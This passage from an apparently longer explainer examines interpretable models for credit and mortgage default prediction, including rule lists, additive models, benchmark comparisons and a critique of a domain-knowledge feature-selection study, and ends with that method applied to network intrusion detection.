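| Market value of shares ÷ total liabilities | 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.450 |
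| Sales ÷ total assets | 110 ÷ 100 = 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.100 |
| **Z-score** | | | **2.045** |

In Altman's sample, every firm above 2.99 had survived and every firm below 1.81 had gone bankrupt. Some firms between those scores had survived and others had gone bankrupt, so this firm is in the grey zone. An analyst can easily work out what would change its score. If the £5 million profit became a £5 million loss and nothing else changed, the score would fall by 3.3 × 0.10 = 0.33 to 1.715, which is in the danger zone. If the share price halved instead, the score would fall to 1.82, just above the 1.81 cut-off.

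The formula classified 95% of the sample correctly using accounts from one year before bankruptcy. Using accounts from two years before, it classified 83% correctly but identified only 72% of the firms that went bankrupt. Half of the firms in the sample were bankrupt, a far higher share than in the economy as a whole, so the 95% figure does not measure how many of the formula's warnings would be false in ordinary use.

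### Trees and rule lists

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads to another question or a prediction. A rule list, which is simpler, checks rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that applies. A single rule reproduces every decision of Model A, the two-feature example from earlier: "If the loan-to-value ratio is high and there is a past delinquency, refuse; otherwise approve."

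Older algorithms such as CART, from 1984, build a tree one question at a time and never reconsider the earlier questions. Rudin says that such methods may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer algorithms search for the tree or list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithms use theorems to rule out large groups of candidates at once.

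### Additive models

A generalised additive model, or GAM, replaces the fixed weight on each feature with a curve. For default risk, it usually adds up the log odds:

log odds of default = starting value + f₁(loan-to-value) + f₂(credit score) + f₃(income) + …

Because the curves can bend, the risk might rise steeply above a loan-to-value ratio of 85% and hardly at all below 70%, which a linear model cannot represent. Suppose the starting value is −3.0 and an applicant's contributions are +0.7 for a 92% loan, +0.6 for her credit score, +0.2 for her debts and +0.1 for her income. The total is −1.4, a risk of about 20%. If the curve gives an 80% loan −0.1, a deposit large enough to reduce her loan to 80% would lower the total to −2.2 and the risk to 10%.

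The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves from small decision trees. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) explains that the algorithm first fits a small tree to one feature, then fits another to the remaining errors using the next feature. It keeps cycling through the features, sometimes for ten thousand rounds. Each tree makes only a tiny correction, so the order of the features hardly matters. The algorithm then adds up each feature's trees to produce one curve, which the user can plot.

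An EBM can also include terms for pairs of features. A term that adds 0.20 when both factors are present lets the EBM match Model A's risks exactly, whereas the best additive approximation without it is wrong by 0.05 for every type of borrower.

Neural networks can supply the curves too. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) give each rating factor its own small network. A plot shows exactly what each network contributes to the price, so nobody needs to understand the weights inside it. The model predicted better than the alternatives in most of their tests.

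### The rule list that matched COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example of a simple replacement is a rule list for predicting arrest within two years, which an algorithm called CORELS found in under a minute:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
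4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-factor model had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using fewer factors also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

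Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that a rule list can match the best machine-learning models. Rudin supports that claim with other studies, which found that complex and simple methods predict reoffending about equally well. The rule list also gives only a yes-or-no prediction, while COMPAS gives a graded score.

### The FICO challenge

Credit data provide a more direct test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin and several collaborators submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) later compared several kinds of model on the same data. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly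 chosen non-defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Additive model with 11 features | 72.3% | 0.790 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Single tree with seven leaves | about 72% | – |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

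For the models tested on ten samples, accuracy typically varied by about two percentage points from one sample to another, so most of the differences between models are too small to matter. The single tree took eight seconds to build. The data seem to cover an unusually risky group in which defaulters and non-defaulters are about equally common, so the result might not carry over to a mortgage book where one loan in 500 defaults.

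Schwartz and colleagues obtained a similar result on LendingClub loans, about 20% of which defaulted. They trained on loans made up to July 2015 and tested on later ones, as a lender would have to. The AUC was 0.665 for logistic regression, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.674 for an EBM. Ten of the 87 features predicted about as well as all of them. The researchers did not tune the models extensively, and XGBoost might have done somewhat better if they had.

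### Why accurate simple models may be common

Rudin and colleagues give a mathematical argument for why interpretable models so often match the accuracy of black boxes. The argument uses the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that predict about equally well.

1. Some outcomes depend on chance. Two borrowers may have identical files, but one later loses a job and defaults. No model can tell them apart in advance.
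2. This noise makes it easy to overfit, or learn accidents of the training data. Modellers who notice it restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those models come close to the best.
3. Simple models can approximate complicated ones. Assume that every complicated model has a simple one within some small distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ.
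4. Picture the Rashomon set as a region, and fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ into it as possible. Each ball is centred on a complicated model, so by step 3 it contains a simple one. If four balls fit, the Rashomon set contains at least four simple models that are about as accurate as the best.

The argument fails if the outcomes contain little noise or if no simple model comes close to the complicated ones. Rudin and colleagues give the example of labels that a complicated formula generates without randomness, which few models may predict well. They also note that an easy problem can have many good models without being noisy.

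This helps explain why a surrogate can be a poor copy of a black box even when a simple model predicts defaults well. A black box's outputs aren't random, since the same file always gets the same answer. A simple model trained to reproduce them will usually lose fidelity, but the same kind of model may lose almost no accuracy if the bank trains it on actual defaults.

"About equally well" also allows some loss of accuracy. If the Rashomon set includes every model within one percentage point of the best, the simple models in it may all be one point worse. A good simple model is likely, by this argument, to exist under these conditions, but a bank still has to find one and measure the difference in accuracy.

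Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had reported the same pattern more than 20 years earlier. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts his response to a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman, who thought that accurate models generally had to be complex. Hoadley disagreed. He found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and that adjusting for interactions between features brought no improvement. The resulting "Fat Scorecard" slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

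Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, whereas Rudin believes it is the norm. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. She thinks Breiman had in mind linear models and CART trees, while she includes trees optimised by newer algorithms and additive models with curves. A scorecard with 36 characteristics is also much harder to work through than a rule list with three rules.

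Rudin adds that a readable model can end up more accurate because people can correct it. In her work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Showing a readable model to the power company's engineers revealed mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions, and fixing them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

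### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Broader comparisons are less favourable to simple models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), the main public benchmark for tabular data, uses 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It rates models by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten times for every loss.

The highest-rated models are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. The user gives the network a table of past cases with known outcomes, and it predicts new cases without further training. The ratings below come from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). LightGBM is a widely used program for boosted trees. The third column shows how much the best method for each dataset would reduce a model's error, on average. The last column illustrates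 this by converting the figure into an AUC for a dataset where the best method reaches 0.80.

| Model | Elo | Average reduction in error from the best method | AUC if the best method had 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra-v2 (foundation model) | 1,761 | 8.4% | 0.78 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17.1% | 0.76 |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% | 0.75 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 988 | 33.8% | 0.70 |

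By these ratings, LightGBM should beat an EBM on about 71% of datasets, a clear but usually small advantage. The gap between EBMs and foundation models is larger, and a few foundation models rate even higher than Mitra-v2, including Kumo-Tabular at 1,957. The EBM entry combines several tuned EBMs, which makes it harder to interpret than a single one. An EBM with default settings was rated 1,192.

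LightGBM's lead over the EBM also depends on the type of outcome, growing from 156 points for predicting a category to 365 for predicting an amount. A bank might therefore give up little performance by using an EBM to predict whether a borrower will default, but more by using one to predict how much money it will lose.

Other comparisons found smaller gaps or a different best model. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), LightGBM averaged an AUC of 0.909 on 24 real datasets and EBMs averaged 0.908. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked models on small datasets with numerical outcomes. The foundation model TabPFN had the best average rank, at 1.63, followed by an EBM at 2.26 and XGBoost at 3.30. Linear regression and a single decision tree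 ranked far lower.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a larger gap in accuracy. A black box reached an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM trained on the same outcomes, so it would rank 17 more pairs out of every 1,000 correctly. A predictor built from the black box's explanations performed nearly as well as the black box itself, and the paper concluded that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and reveals almost as much as the GAM would. This is a reasonable argument for black boxes when the aim is to understand overall patterns, but it is weaker for a refused applicant, who needs to know what actually determined the black box's decision.

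Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" on many noisy problems and could not do so. The TabArena results cast doubt on that claim for tabular data in general. It may still hold for loan default, since logistic regression performed nearly as well as the best models on both the FICO and LendingClub data, but neither comparison included a foundation model. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) suggests that these models may help most when a lender has few past cases or few defaults to learn from, because they bring in information from other data.

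Among interpretable models, the choice often makes little difference to accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable models on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) did best overall, but for yes/no outcomes, the results of most of the others overlapped too much to rank them clearly. A bank could reasonably try several and keep the one its staff find easiest to read.

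### When a small gap matters

A small difference in accuracy can be worth a lot to a large lender. Suppose 2,000 of a bank's applicants each year would default if given a loan, and a black box rejects 40 more of them than a scorecard does while rejecting the same number of applicants overall. If an average default costs £15,000, the black box saves £600,000 a year. Schwartz and colleagues also cite estimates that banks could hold 12.4% to 17% less regulatory capital by using machine learning for credit risk. An EBM might achieve part of this reduction, since it is also a machine-learning model.

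The bank has to weigh such savings against the cost of unnoticed errors in a black box, which requires measuring the gap on its own data. Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. Her stronger proposal is to ban the black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Either rule would change the incentives of companies that sell secret models. These companies currently have little reason to look for a simple alternative that customers could use for free.

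Building a good interpretable model takes time and expertise, but a black box can help. Schwartz and colleagues used SHAP values from XGBoost to choose the ten features for their EBM. Jia and colleagues' program explains TabPFN's prediction for each case, counts which combinations of features appear most often, and adds those to an EBM. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of a GAM directly. An unfaithful explanation does little harm when developers use it only to choose features, because they can check whether the finished model predicts real outcomes well.

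### Images and text

Interpretable models have more trouble with images and text because each input means little on its own. People can understand "income below £20,000" as a reason, but not "pixel 40,112 is dark". A short rule list about pixels would be useless, since the same dog can appear anywhere in a picture. The model has to build its own features, such as ears or fur, out of thousands of pixels. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that each question in a decision tree tests only one input, which limits trees when the inputs are poorly defined.

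The Rashomon-set argument also gives less reason to expect a simple solution for image problems. Rudin points out that a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, whereas a borrower with a given file may or may not default. When the labels have so little noise, a more complicated model can keep getting more accurate. Some image problems are noisier, such as predicting from a scan whether a patient will fall ill in five years.

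Rudin proposes finding a form of interpretability that suits images. She helped to develop a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images. To identify a bird, it might match the head to a typical clay-coloured sparrow's head and the throat to a typical throat, then add up the weighted similarities for each species. The network uses these comparisons to make its prediction, so they are not post-hoc explanations. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. However, their similarity calculations are hard to follow, so a person can see that two patches matched but not whether they matched in colour, shape or texture.

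### Readable models that people still cannot follow

A model in a readable form can still be too large for a person to read. In the comparison on 24 real datasets, EBMs contained 2,278 components on average, while the more compact models had roughly 100 and their AUC was about 0.01 lower. A decision tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 leaves. An applicant can follow her own path through the ten questions, but an auditor who wants to understand the tree's decisions for all applicants has far more to check.

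An interpretable model may also use obscure features. One of the most useful features in the FICO data is "ExternalRiskEstimate", a summary of risk markers from outside the lender. A decision tree that splits on whether this number is below 70 is easy to follow, but the applicant still doesn't know what lowered the number.

When features are correlated, their individual weights are an unreliable guide to how each one affects the outcome. Suppose the number of missed card payments nearly always equals the number of missed loan payments. A model that weights them 0.15 and 0.15 will predict almost the same as one that weights them 0.50 and −0.20, since both pairs add up to 0.30. But a reader of the second model would conclude that missing loan payments lowers the risk. Altman's formula has a similar difficulty. The ratio of sales to assets hardly distinguished bankrupt firms from healthy ones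 by itself, yet it was the second most useful ratio when combined with the other four.

Terms for pairs of features are even easier to misread. Schwartz and colleagues found an interaction that seemed to make people with small loans and high incomes riskier than people with large loans and low incomes. Taken separately, loan size and income had the effects a banker would expect. The interaction term may have corrected the two separate curves where their combined effect was overstated, so nobody should interpret it without them. Including nine such terms improved performance by at most 0.4%, and the researchers suggested that lenders could sometimes leave them all out.

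Even a small, clear model describes only one of many ways to fit the data. Rudin and colleagues measured how much the FICO models relied on each feature by shuffling its values among borrowers and recording how much the model's error grew. Shuffling the share of available credit in use raised the logistic regression's error by 23%, more than any other feature they reported. The same shuffling did not affect the error of the two-layer additive model, which relied most on recent credit inquiries. An applicant who uses most of her available credit could therefore get different reasons from two readable models of similar accuracy, and each reason would correctly describe the model it came from.

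Rudin and colleagues see this variety as an opportunity. Their program TreeFARMS can list all the small decision trees that are nearly as accurate as the best one. An interactive display let users browse the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data. A credit expert could use such a list to discard trees that contradict what lenders know about borrowers. A lender could also use it to pick the tree whose reasons are easiest to defend, so an auditor may need to see the trees the lender rejected.

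## The bankruptcy-prediction study: replacing raw features with credit concepts

Experts can shape a model before training by deciding which features go into it. Islam, Bundy, Eberle and Ghafoor tried this on mortgage default. They cut the 30 features recorded for each loan to eight that other researchers often use and that cover the five Cs of credit, a checklist lenders use to judge borrowers. They then trained five kinds of black-box model on each version of the data. They wanted a black box that predicts about as well as before but gives its answers in terms a banker already knows.

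The study uses data on household mortgages from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from US lenders, although its title mentions bankruptcy prediction. The data contain no company failures, the outcome Altman's Z-score predicts, and a household can default on a mortgage without going bankrupt. The data also contain no refused applicants, because lenders had approved every loan.

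### From 33 papers to 25 sets of features

Islam and Bundy took their domain knowledge from published research. They listed the features in 33 papers on mortgage default and found credit score in 26 of them and the loan-to-value ratio in 20. To find features that researchers use together, they ran Apriori, a 1994 algorithm that can also find products that shoppers tend to buy together. It measures how common a set of features is by its support:

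support = papers that use every feature in the set ÷ all papers

Suppose there are only four papers:

| Paper | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | credit score, loan-to-value, interest rate |
| 2 | credit score, loan-to-value, interest rate |
| 3 | credit score, loan-to-value, delinquency |
| 4 | credit score, postcode |

If the minimum support is 0.5, a set must appear in at least two papers to count as frequent. Apriori starts with single features. It keeps credit score (support 1), loan-to-value (0.75) and interest rate (0.5), and drops delinquency and postcode (0.25 each). A set can't be more common than its rarest member, so Apriori doesn't need to count any larger set that contains delinquency or postcode. It then counts the pairs of the remaining features, and finally all three together, which have a support of 0.5. This gives seven frequent sets: three single features, three pairs and one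 triple.

Islam and Bundy set the minimum support at 0.05, so a set of features counted as frequent if at least two of the 33 papers used it. Apriori found 4,691 such sets with up to eight features. The researchers wanted sets large enough to cover all five Cs, so they kept the 231 with exactly eight features, then narrowed these to the 25 that covered all five. They didn't need to require eight features, because five well-chosen ones could also have covered the five Cs.

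These counts make the agreement among researchers look broader than it was. Two papers that share 11 features can produce 165 different sets of eight. The study prints six of the final 25 sets, and all six include the borrower's current delinquency, a feature that only four of the 33 papers used. Each of the six sets can therefore come from at most four papers.

A feature can also be common because it is easy to get. Freddie Mac's dataset was the most popular in the 33 papers, so researchers may have used its columns just because they were available. Unemployment is not among the 17 features that at least four papers used, even though two of the papers have it in their titles and losing a job is an obvious reason to stop paying a mortgage.

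### Matching features to the five Cs

Islam and Bundy assigned features to the five Cs using an Investopedia article and a 2008 paper on neural networks for credit risk. The last column shows their set 5, which worked best for three of the five black boxes.

| Concept | What a lender wants to know | Features assigned to it | Features in set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Does the borrower have a record of repaying? | credit scores | credit score |
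| Capacity | Can the borrower afford the payments? | debt-to-income ratio, current delinquency | current delinquency |
| Capital | How much does the borrower own, compared with what they owe? | original and current loan balance | original and current loan balance |
| Collateral | What is the pledged property worth? | loan-to-value ratios | original combined loan-to-value ratio |
| Conditions | What is the state of the economy? | interest rates, US state, postcode | original and current interest rate |

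The eighth feature in set 5, the number of borrowers on the loan, belongs to none of the five Cs.

Some of the features match their credit concepts only loosely. A loan balance measures what the borrower owes, but not their savings or other assets. Missed payments could equally be evidence of character. A state or postcode gives the location of the house, which stays the same while the local economy changes. A loan officer who reads that "capital" raised a borrower's risk might therefore think the borrower had too little saved, when the model's only measure of capital was the size of the loan.

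### Results with 30 features and with eight

The sample contained 113,130 loans, including 198 defaults. Islam and Bundy removed 24 of the original 54 features, which a random forest had ranked as unimportant. They trained on 70% of the loans and tested on the other 30%, about 33,900 loans. Every recall score they report corresponds to a whole number of defaults out of 59, so each score can be converted into the number of defaults the model caught. Extra trees is a variant of the random forest that picks the cut-offs in its questions at random.

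| Black box | Defaults caught, 30 features | Defaults caught, 8 features | False alarms, 30 features | False alarms, 8 features | AUC, 30 features | AUC, 8 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 49 | 50 | 9 | 13 | 0.980 | 0.924 |
| Support vector machine | 52 | 45 | 94 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Random forest | 49 | 55 | 0 | 1 | 0.958 | 0.983 |
| Extra trees | 49 | 47 | 0 | 1 | 0.966 | 1.000 |
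| Gradient boosting | 55 | 56 | 4 | 2 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Islam and Bundy conclude that the smaller set brings "little or no compromise in performance". That is a reasonable summary for four of the five black boxes, but the support vector machine missed seven more defaults and raised six more false alarms. They also write that the algorithms have better recall and precision overall with eight features, but the results don't support this. Recall rose for three algorithms and fell for two, while precision rose only for gradient boosting.

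Every algorithm had the same accuracy, to three decimal places, with eight features as with 30. The researchers call this surprising but rightly put little weight on it, because defaults are so rare that always predicting "no default" would be 99.8% accurate. The support vector machine was less accurate than that, at 99.7%.

Some of the changes in recall may come from the cut-off above which a model predicts default, rather than from the features. With eight features, extra trees had an AUC that rounds to 1.000, so it ranked nearly every defaulter as riskier than nearly every non-defaulter. It still missed 12 of the 59 defaults, and a lower cut-off would probably have caught more of them but raised a few false alarms. The support vector machine's AUC rose slightly even though it caught seven fewer defaults.

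### The best of 25 attempts

Islam and Bundy tested each black-box model once with the 30 features but 25 times with eight, using a different set of eight each time. They reported the best of the 25 results. They appear to have chosen it by its score on the same test loans, so that score may be partly due to luck.

Luck could explain much of the random forest's improvement from 49 to 55 defaults caught. If none of the 25 sets were really better than the 30 features, and each gave the model an 83% chance of catching any given default, an average attempt would catch 49 of the 59 defaults, and the best of 25 independent attempts would catch about 54. This rough calculation exaggerates the effect of luck, because the feature sets overlap and all the attempts used the same borrowers. The usual safeguard is to choose the feature set on one group of loans and measure its performance on another.

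The study also lacks a comparison that would show whether the five Cs made any difference. Removing features can improve a model, whatever the features mean, because it leaves fewer chance patterns in the training data for the model to learn. Islam and Bundy suspected that their models with 30 features had learned such patterns. They could have tested the 206 sets of eight features that did not cover the five Cs. If those had predicted equally well, the benefit would have come from using fewer features rather than from credit concepts.

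### Features that may give away the answer

The models in this study have AUCs from 0.924 to 1.000, much higher than the best AUCs on the FICO (0.806) and LendingClub (0.674) data. Mortgages are a different kind of loan, which might explain the gap, but a more worrying possibility is that some features already contain the outcome.

Current delinquency is the feature most likely to give away the outcome. Freddie Mac's *Single-Family Loan-Level Dataset General User Guide* (2026) defines it as a code for how late the borrower is, where 0 means less than 30 days, 1 means 30 to 59 days and 3 means 90 to 119 days. A special code marks homes that Freddie Mac has already repossessed. Islam and Bundy never define default, and don't say which month the delinquency code comes from. If default meant being at least 90 days late, and the code came from the same month, the rule "predict default if the code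 is 3 or more, or shows a repossession" would find every default without any machine learning. A code from a year earlier would be a legitimate early warning.

The current balance could cause a similar problem, because it falls to zero when a loan ends, whether the borrower paid it off or lost the home. The current interest rate may also reveal that a borrower has had trouble paying. Freddie Mac's standard dataset covers fixed-rate loans, so the current rate should equal the original one unless the lender has modified the loan, which lenders often do for borrowers who are struggling. A reader who sees "current interest rate" under "conditions" would think of the economy, but the model may be using the rate to identify borrowers who have already needed help.

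If one or two features nearly reveal the outcome, any set that includes them will do well, so the comparison between 30 features and eight is not very informative. All the winning sets include current delinquency. Repeating the comparison without the features recorded after the loan begins would have made it more convincing.

Those features also prevent a bank from using the model to approve or refuse mortgage applications, because an applicant has no delinquency or current balance on the loan yet. The bank could use the model to monitor existing loans, but the model's explanations would not be reasons for refusing an application.

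Postcode raises a separate question about fairness. Of the five black boxes, only the support vector machine has postcode in its winning set. Since postcode can stand in for race, that model may treat racial groups differently without having race as a feature. Freddie Mac publishes only the first three digits, which cover a wide area, so the link to race is weaker but may still exist. Grouping postcode under "economic conditions", one of the five Cs, could make the problem harder to notice because the label sounds like an ordinary business reason. An auditor would need to look at the features under the label and test how they affect different groups.

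### The missing explanation for each borrower

The five models were still black boxes after the change, since a random forest with eight features still combines many trees. Islam and Bundy proposed to show a borrower's risk as a sum:

risk of default = contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + … + contribution of feature 8

They also suggested adding up the contributions within each of the five Cs, but they did not calculate any contributions and left the method to future work. They discussed LIME and SHAP as candidates and described the limits of both. This is awkward, because they criticised post-hoc explanations as potentially misleading but would need one to explain any single prediction.

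Two years later, in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021) trained a random forest on Freddie Mac data as an example. They list the same eight features as set 5. For one borrower, the model predicted a risk of 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53. Shapley values attributed 0.36 of the 0.47 difference to the current balance. The average of 0.53 suggests that the sample had far more defaults than the original data, where fewer than one loan in 500 had defaulted.

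The survey also ranked the features for the model as a whole by shuffling their values. Current balance came first and credit score came last, which would surprise most lenders. In the earlier study, 26 of the 33 papers had used credit scores. The current balance may have revealed the outcome, or the credit score may have added little to the data on missed payments. Experts can approve of every feature in a model and still not expect how the model uses them.

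Islam and colleagues describe their domain-knowledge method as free of simulation or emulation, unlike LIME and SHAP. This is true of the choice of features, but not of the contributions for a single borrower, which come from Shapley values and have all their usual limits.

No borrower, loan officer or auditor took part in the 2019 experiment. Islam and Bundy write that their method "clearly" makes the models more explainable, because the output comes from a short list of familiar features. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The 2021 survey still listed studies with people as future work.

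### What a shorter list of features is good for

The method gives the black-box model fewer and more familiar features. A new employee at the bank can read the eight feature names in a minute and ask sensible questions about them. An anonymous composite such as "factor 17" is unlikely to make the list, because a feature qualifies only if other researchers have used it. Any reasons a post-hoc method produces for a decision will refer to things like the size of the loan relative to the property's value.

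Fewer features also make the model easier to test. An auditor checking how each pair of features interacts has 28 pairs to examine instead of 435. An exact SHAP calculation covers 256 sets of features instead of more than a billion, so a bank with the smaller model could avoid the approximations that larger models need.

The models also trained faster. The neural network's running time fell from 459 seconds to 23, and gradient boosting's fell from 625 to 373. But trying all 25 feature sets at 23 seconds each would take the neural network almost ten minutes, longer than it took with all 30 features. The bank saves time only when it later retrains the model with a set it has already chosen.

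Grouping contributions under the five Cs can help a borrower who doesn't want eight separate numbers, but it also affects which C looks most important. In set 5, capital and conditions each have two features, while collateral has one. If each feature added 0.05 to a borrower's risk, capital would get 0.10 and collateral 0.05. The borrower might conclude that capital was the bigger problem, although the difference comes entirely from how the researchers assigned features to the Cs.

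### A score for explainability

Islam and Bundy could not say how much more explainable their models had become. Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, proposed a formula to measure it:

E = w₁/Nᵢ + w₂/Nₒ + w₃(1 − I)

Nᵢ is the number of features that go into the model, and Nₒ is the number of items in the explanation. I measures how strongly the features interact, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three weights add up to 1, and each is one third by default. The formula is based on the idea that people can handle about seven pieces of information at once, which comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller.

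The researchers applied the formula to three versions of the mortgage models. The first used all 30 features, the second used seven that match the five Cs, and the third combined those seven into five new features, one for each C. They calculated each new feature by multiplying each related feature's value by its correlation coefficient and adding the results.

| Version | Features, Nᵢ | Items in explanation, Nₒ | Interaction, I | Score, E |
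|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 30 | 30 | 0.556 | 0.170 |
| Features matching the five Cs | 7 | 7 | 0.523 | 0.254 |
| One constructed feature per C | 7 | 5 | 0.525 | 0.272 |

The first and last scores are easy to check:

original features: (1/30 + 1/30 + 0.444) ÷ 3 = 0.1702

constructed features: (1/7 + 1/5 + 0.4749) ÷ 3 = 0.2726

Both agree with the published scores of 0.1701 and 0.2723, apart from rounding. Islam and colleagues describe the increase as a 60% improvement in explainability. About 90% of the increase (0.092 of 0.102) comes from the first two terms, which only count features and items, because those counts fell from 30 to seven and five. The remaining 10% comes from slightly weaker interactions.

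The formula has no term for domain knowledge. If the researchers had renamed the seven features "factor 1" through "factor 7", the score would have stayed the same, even though familiar names are the method's main advantage. The score also doesn't measure whether the explanation is faithful or whether the model predicts well. Any model with a single feature gets the highest possible score of 1, even if that feature is unrelated to default, because nothing can interact with it and both counts are 1.

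Switching to an additive model and keeping all 30 features would have raised the score more than replacing them with five credit concepts, even though the method is meant to improve on models that use raw features. An additive model has no interactions, so it would score (1/30 + 1/30 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.356, compared with 0.272 for a black box with the five concepts.

Islam and colleagues also argue that SHAP would leave the original score at 0.17, because it gives a number for each of the 30 features and so doesn't shorten the explanation. But SHAP values can be added together, so a bank could group the 30 values under five headings and show the borrower five totals. This would raise the score to (1/30 + 1/5 + 0.444) ÷ 3 = 0.226 without changing the model.

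The score is a functionally-grounded measure in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, so it needs support from experiments with people, which Islam and colleagues left for later. They do cite one experiment in which participants predicted a model's output better when the model was transparent and had few features. That result supports using fewer features, but not the score's particular weights. The participants could also see how the model worked, which a borrower facing a random forest cannot.

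### The same method on network attacks

The researchers next tried their approach on computer security in *Domain Knowledge Aided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2020). They used records of network traffic with 78 features, such as the average packet size. About a fifth of the records came from attacks. In place of the five Cs, they used three security principles: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it trustworthy) and availability (keeping it usable).

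They first decided which principles each of 14 attacks violates. For example, a denial-of-service attack violates availability because it floods a server with requests until the server stops responding. They then took the three most important features for detecting each attack, according to a random forest that other researchers had trained, and labelled those features with the principles the attack violates. This left 22 features. An algorithm had chosen them, so the domain knowledge supplied only the labels.

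In a more extreme version, they reduced the 22 features to three totals, one for each principle. They rescaled every feature to between 0 and 1, then added it to the total if higher values went with attacks and subtracted it if higher values went with harmless traffic. The table shows the results for the five black boxes.

| Black box | Recall: 78 features | Recall: 22 features | Recall: 3 totals | Precision: 78 features | Precision: 22 features | Precision: 3 totals |
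|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Extra trees | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Support vector machine | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Cutting the features from 78 to 22 barely reduced the random forest's performance. Of every 1,000 attacks, it missed about three with all the features and five or six with 22. The neural network and the support vector machine lost more performance, so Islam and colleagues are right to call the loss negligible only for the tree-based models.

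The models performed much worse with the three totals. The random forest missed about 200 of every 1,000 attacks, and two-thirds of the neural network's alarms were false. Adding features together loses information. If two features both count towards availability, a record with values of 0.9 and 0.1 has the same total as one with 0.1 and 0.9, so the model cannot distinguish them, even if only the first is typical of an attack. The five constructed features in the mortgage study have the same weakness, although the researchers reported only a small loss there.

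The totals also explain less than an analyst might expect from their names. The only attacks that the researchers connected with integrity also violate confidentiality and availability, so every feature in the integrity total is also in the other two. An analyst therefore can't conclude from a high integrity total that someone has tampered with data. The researchers again needed a post-hoc method, from the iml software package, to show how much each principle contributed to a particular alarm.

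Islam and colleagues also claim that domain knowledge helps the models detect new kinds of attack. To test this, for each of the 14 types of attack, they removed that type from the training data, retrained the model, and counted how many attacks of that type it caught. The random forest with 22 features did better than the one with all 78 on two types, equally well on four and worse on eight. One of the two types it did better on was SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database through a web form. The researchers highlight that only the model with 22 features detected it, but the test data contained a single example. On the other type, the model with 22 features caught about two more attacks out of 4,973.

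They obtained a more striking result with the three totals and naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats features as independent. It caught every example of eight attack types missing from its training data. However, when the researchers trained it on all the attacks, its precision was only 0.27, and it raised an alarm for nearly half of all harmless traffic. A detector that raises so many false alarms will catch many new attacks by chance. The researchers recommend it only as an additional, tentative warning system.

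### Later uses

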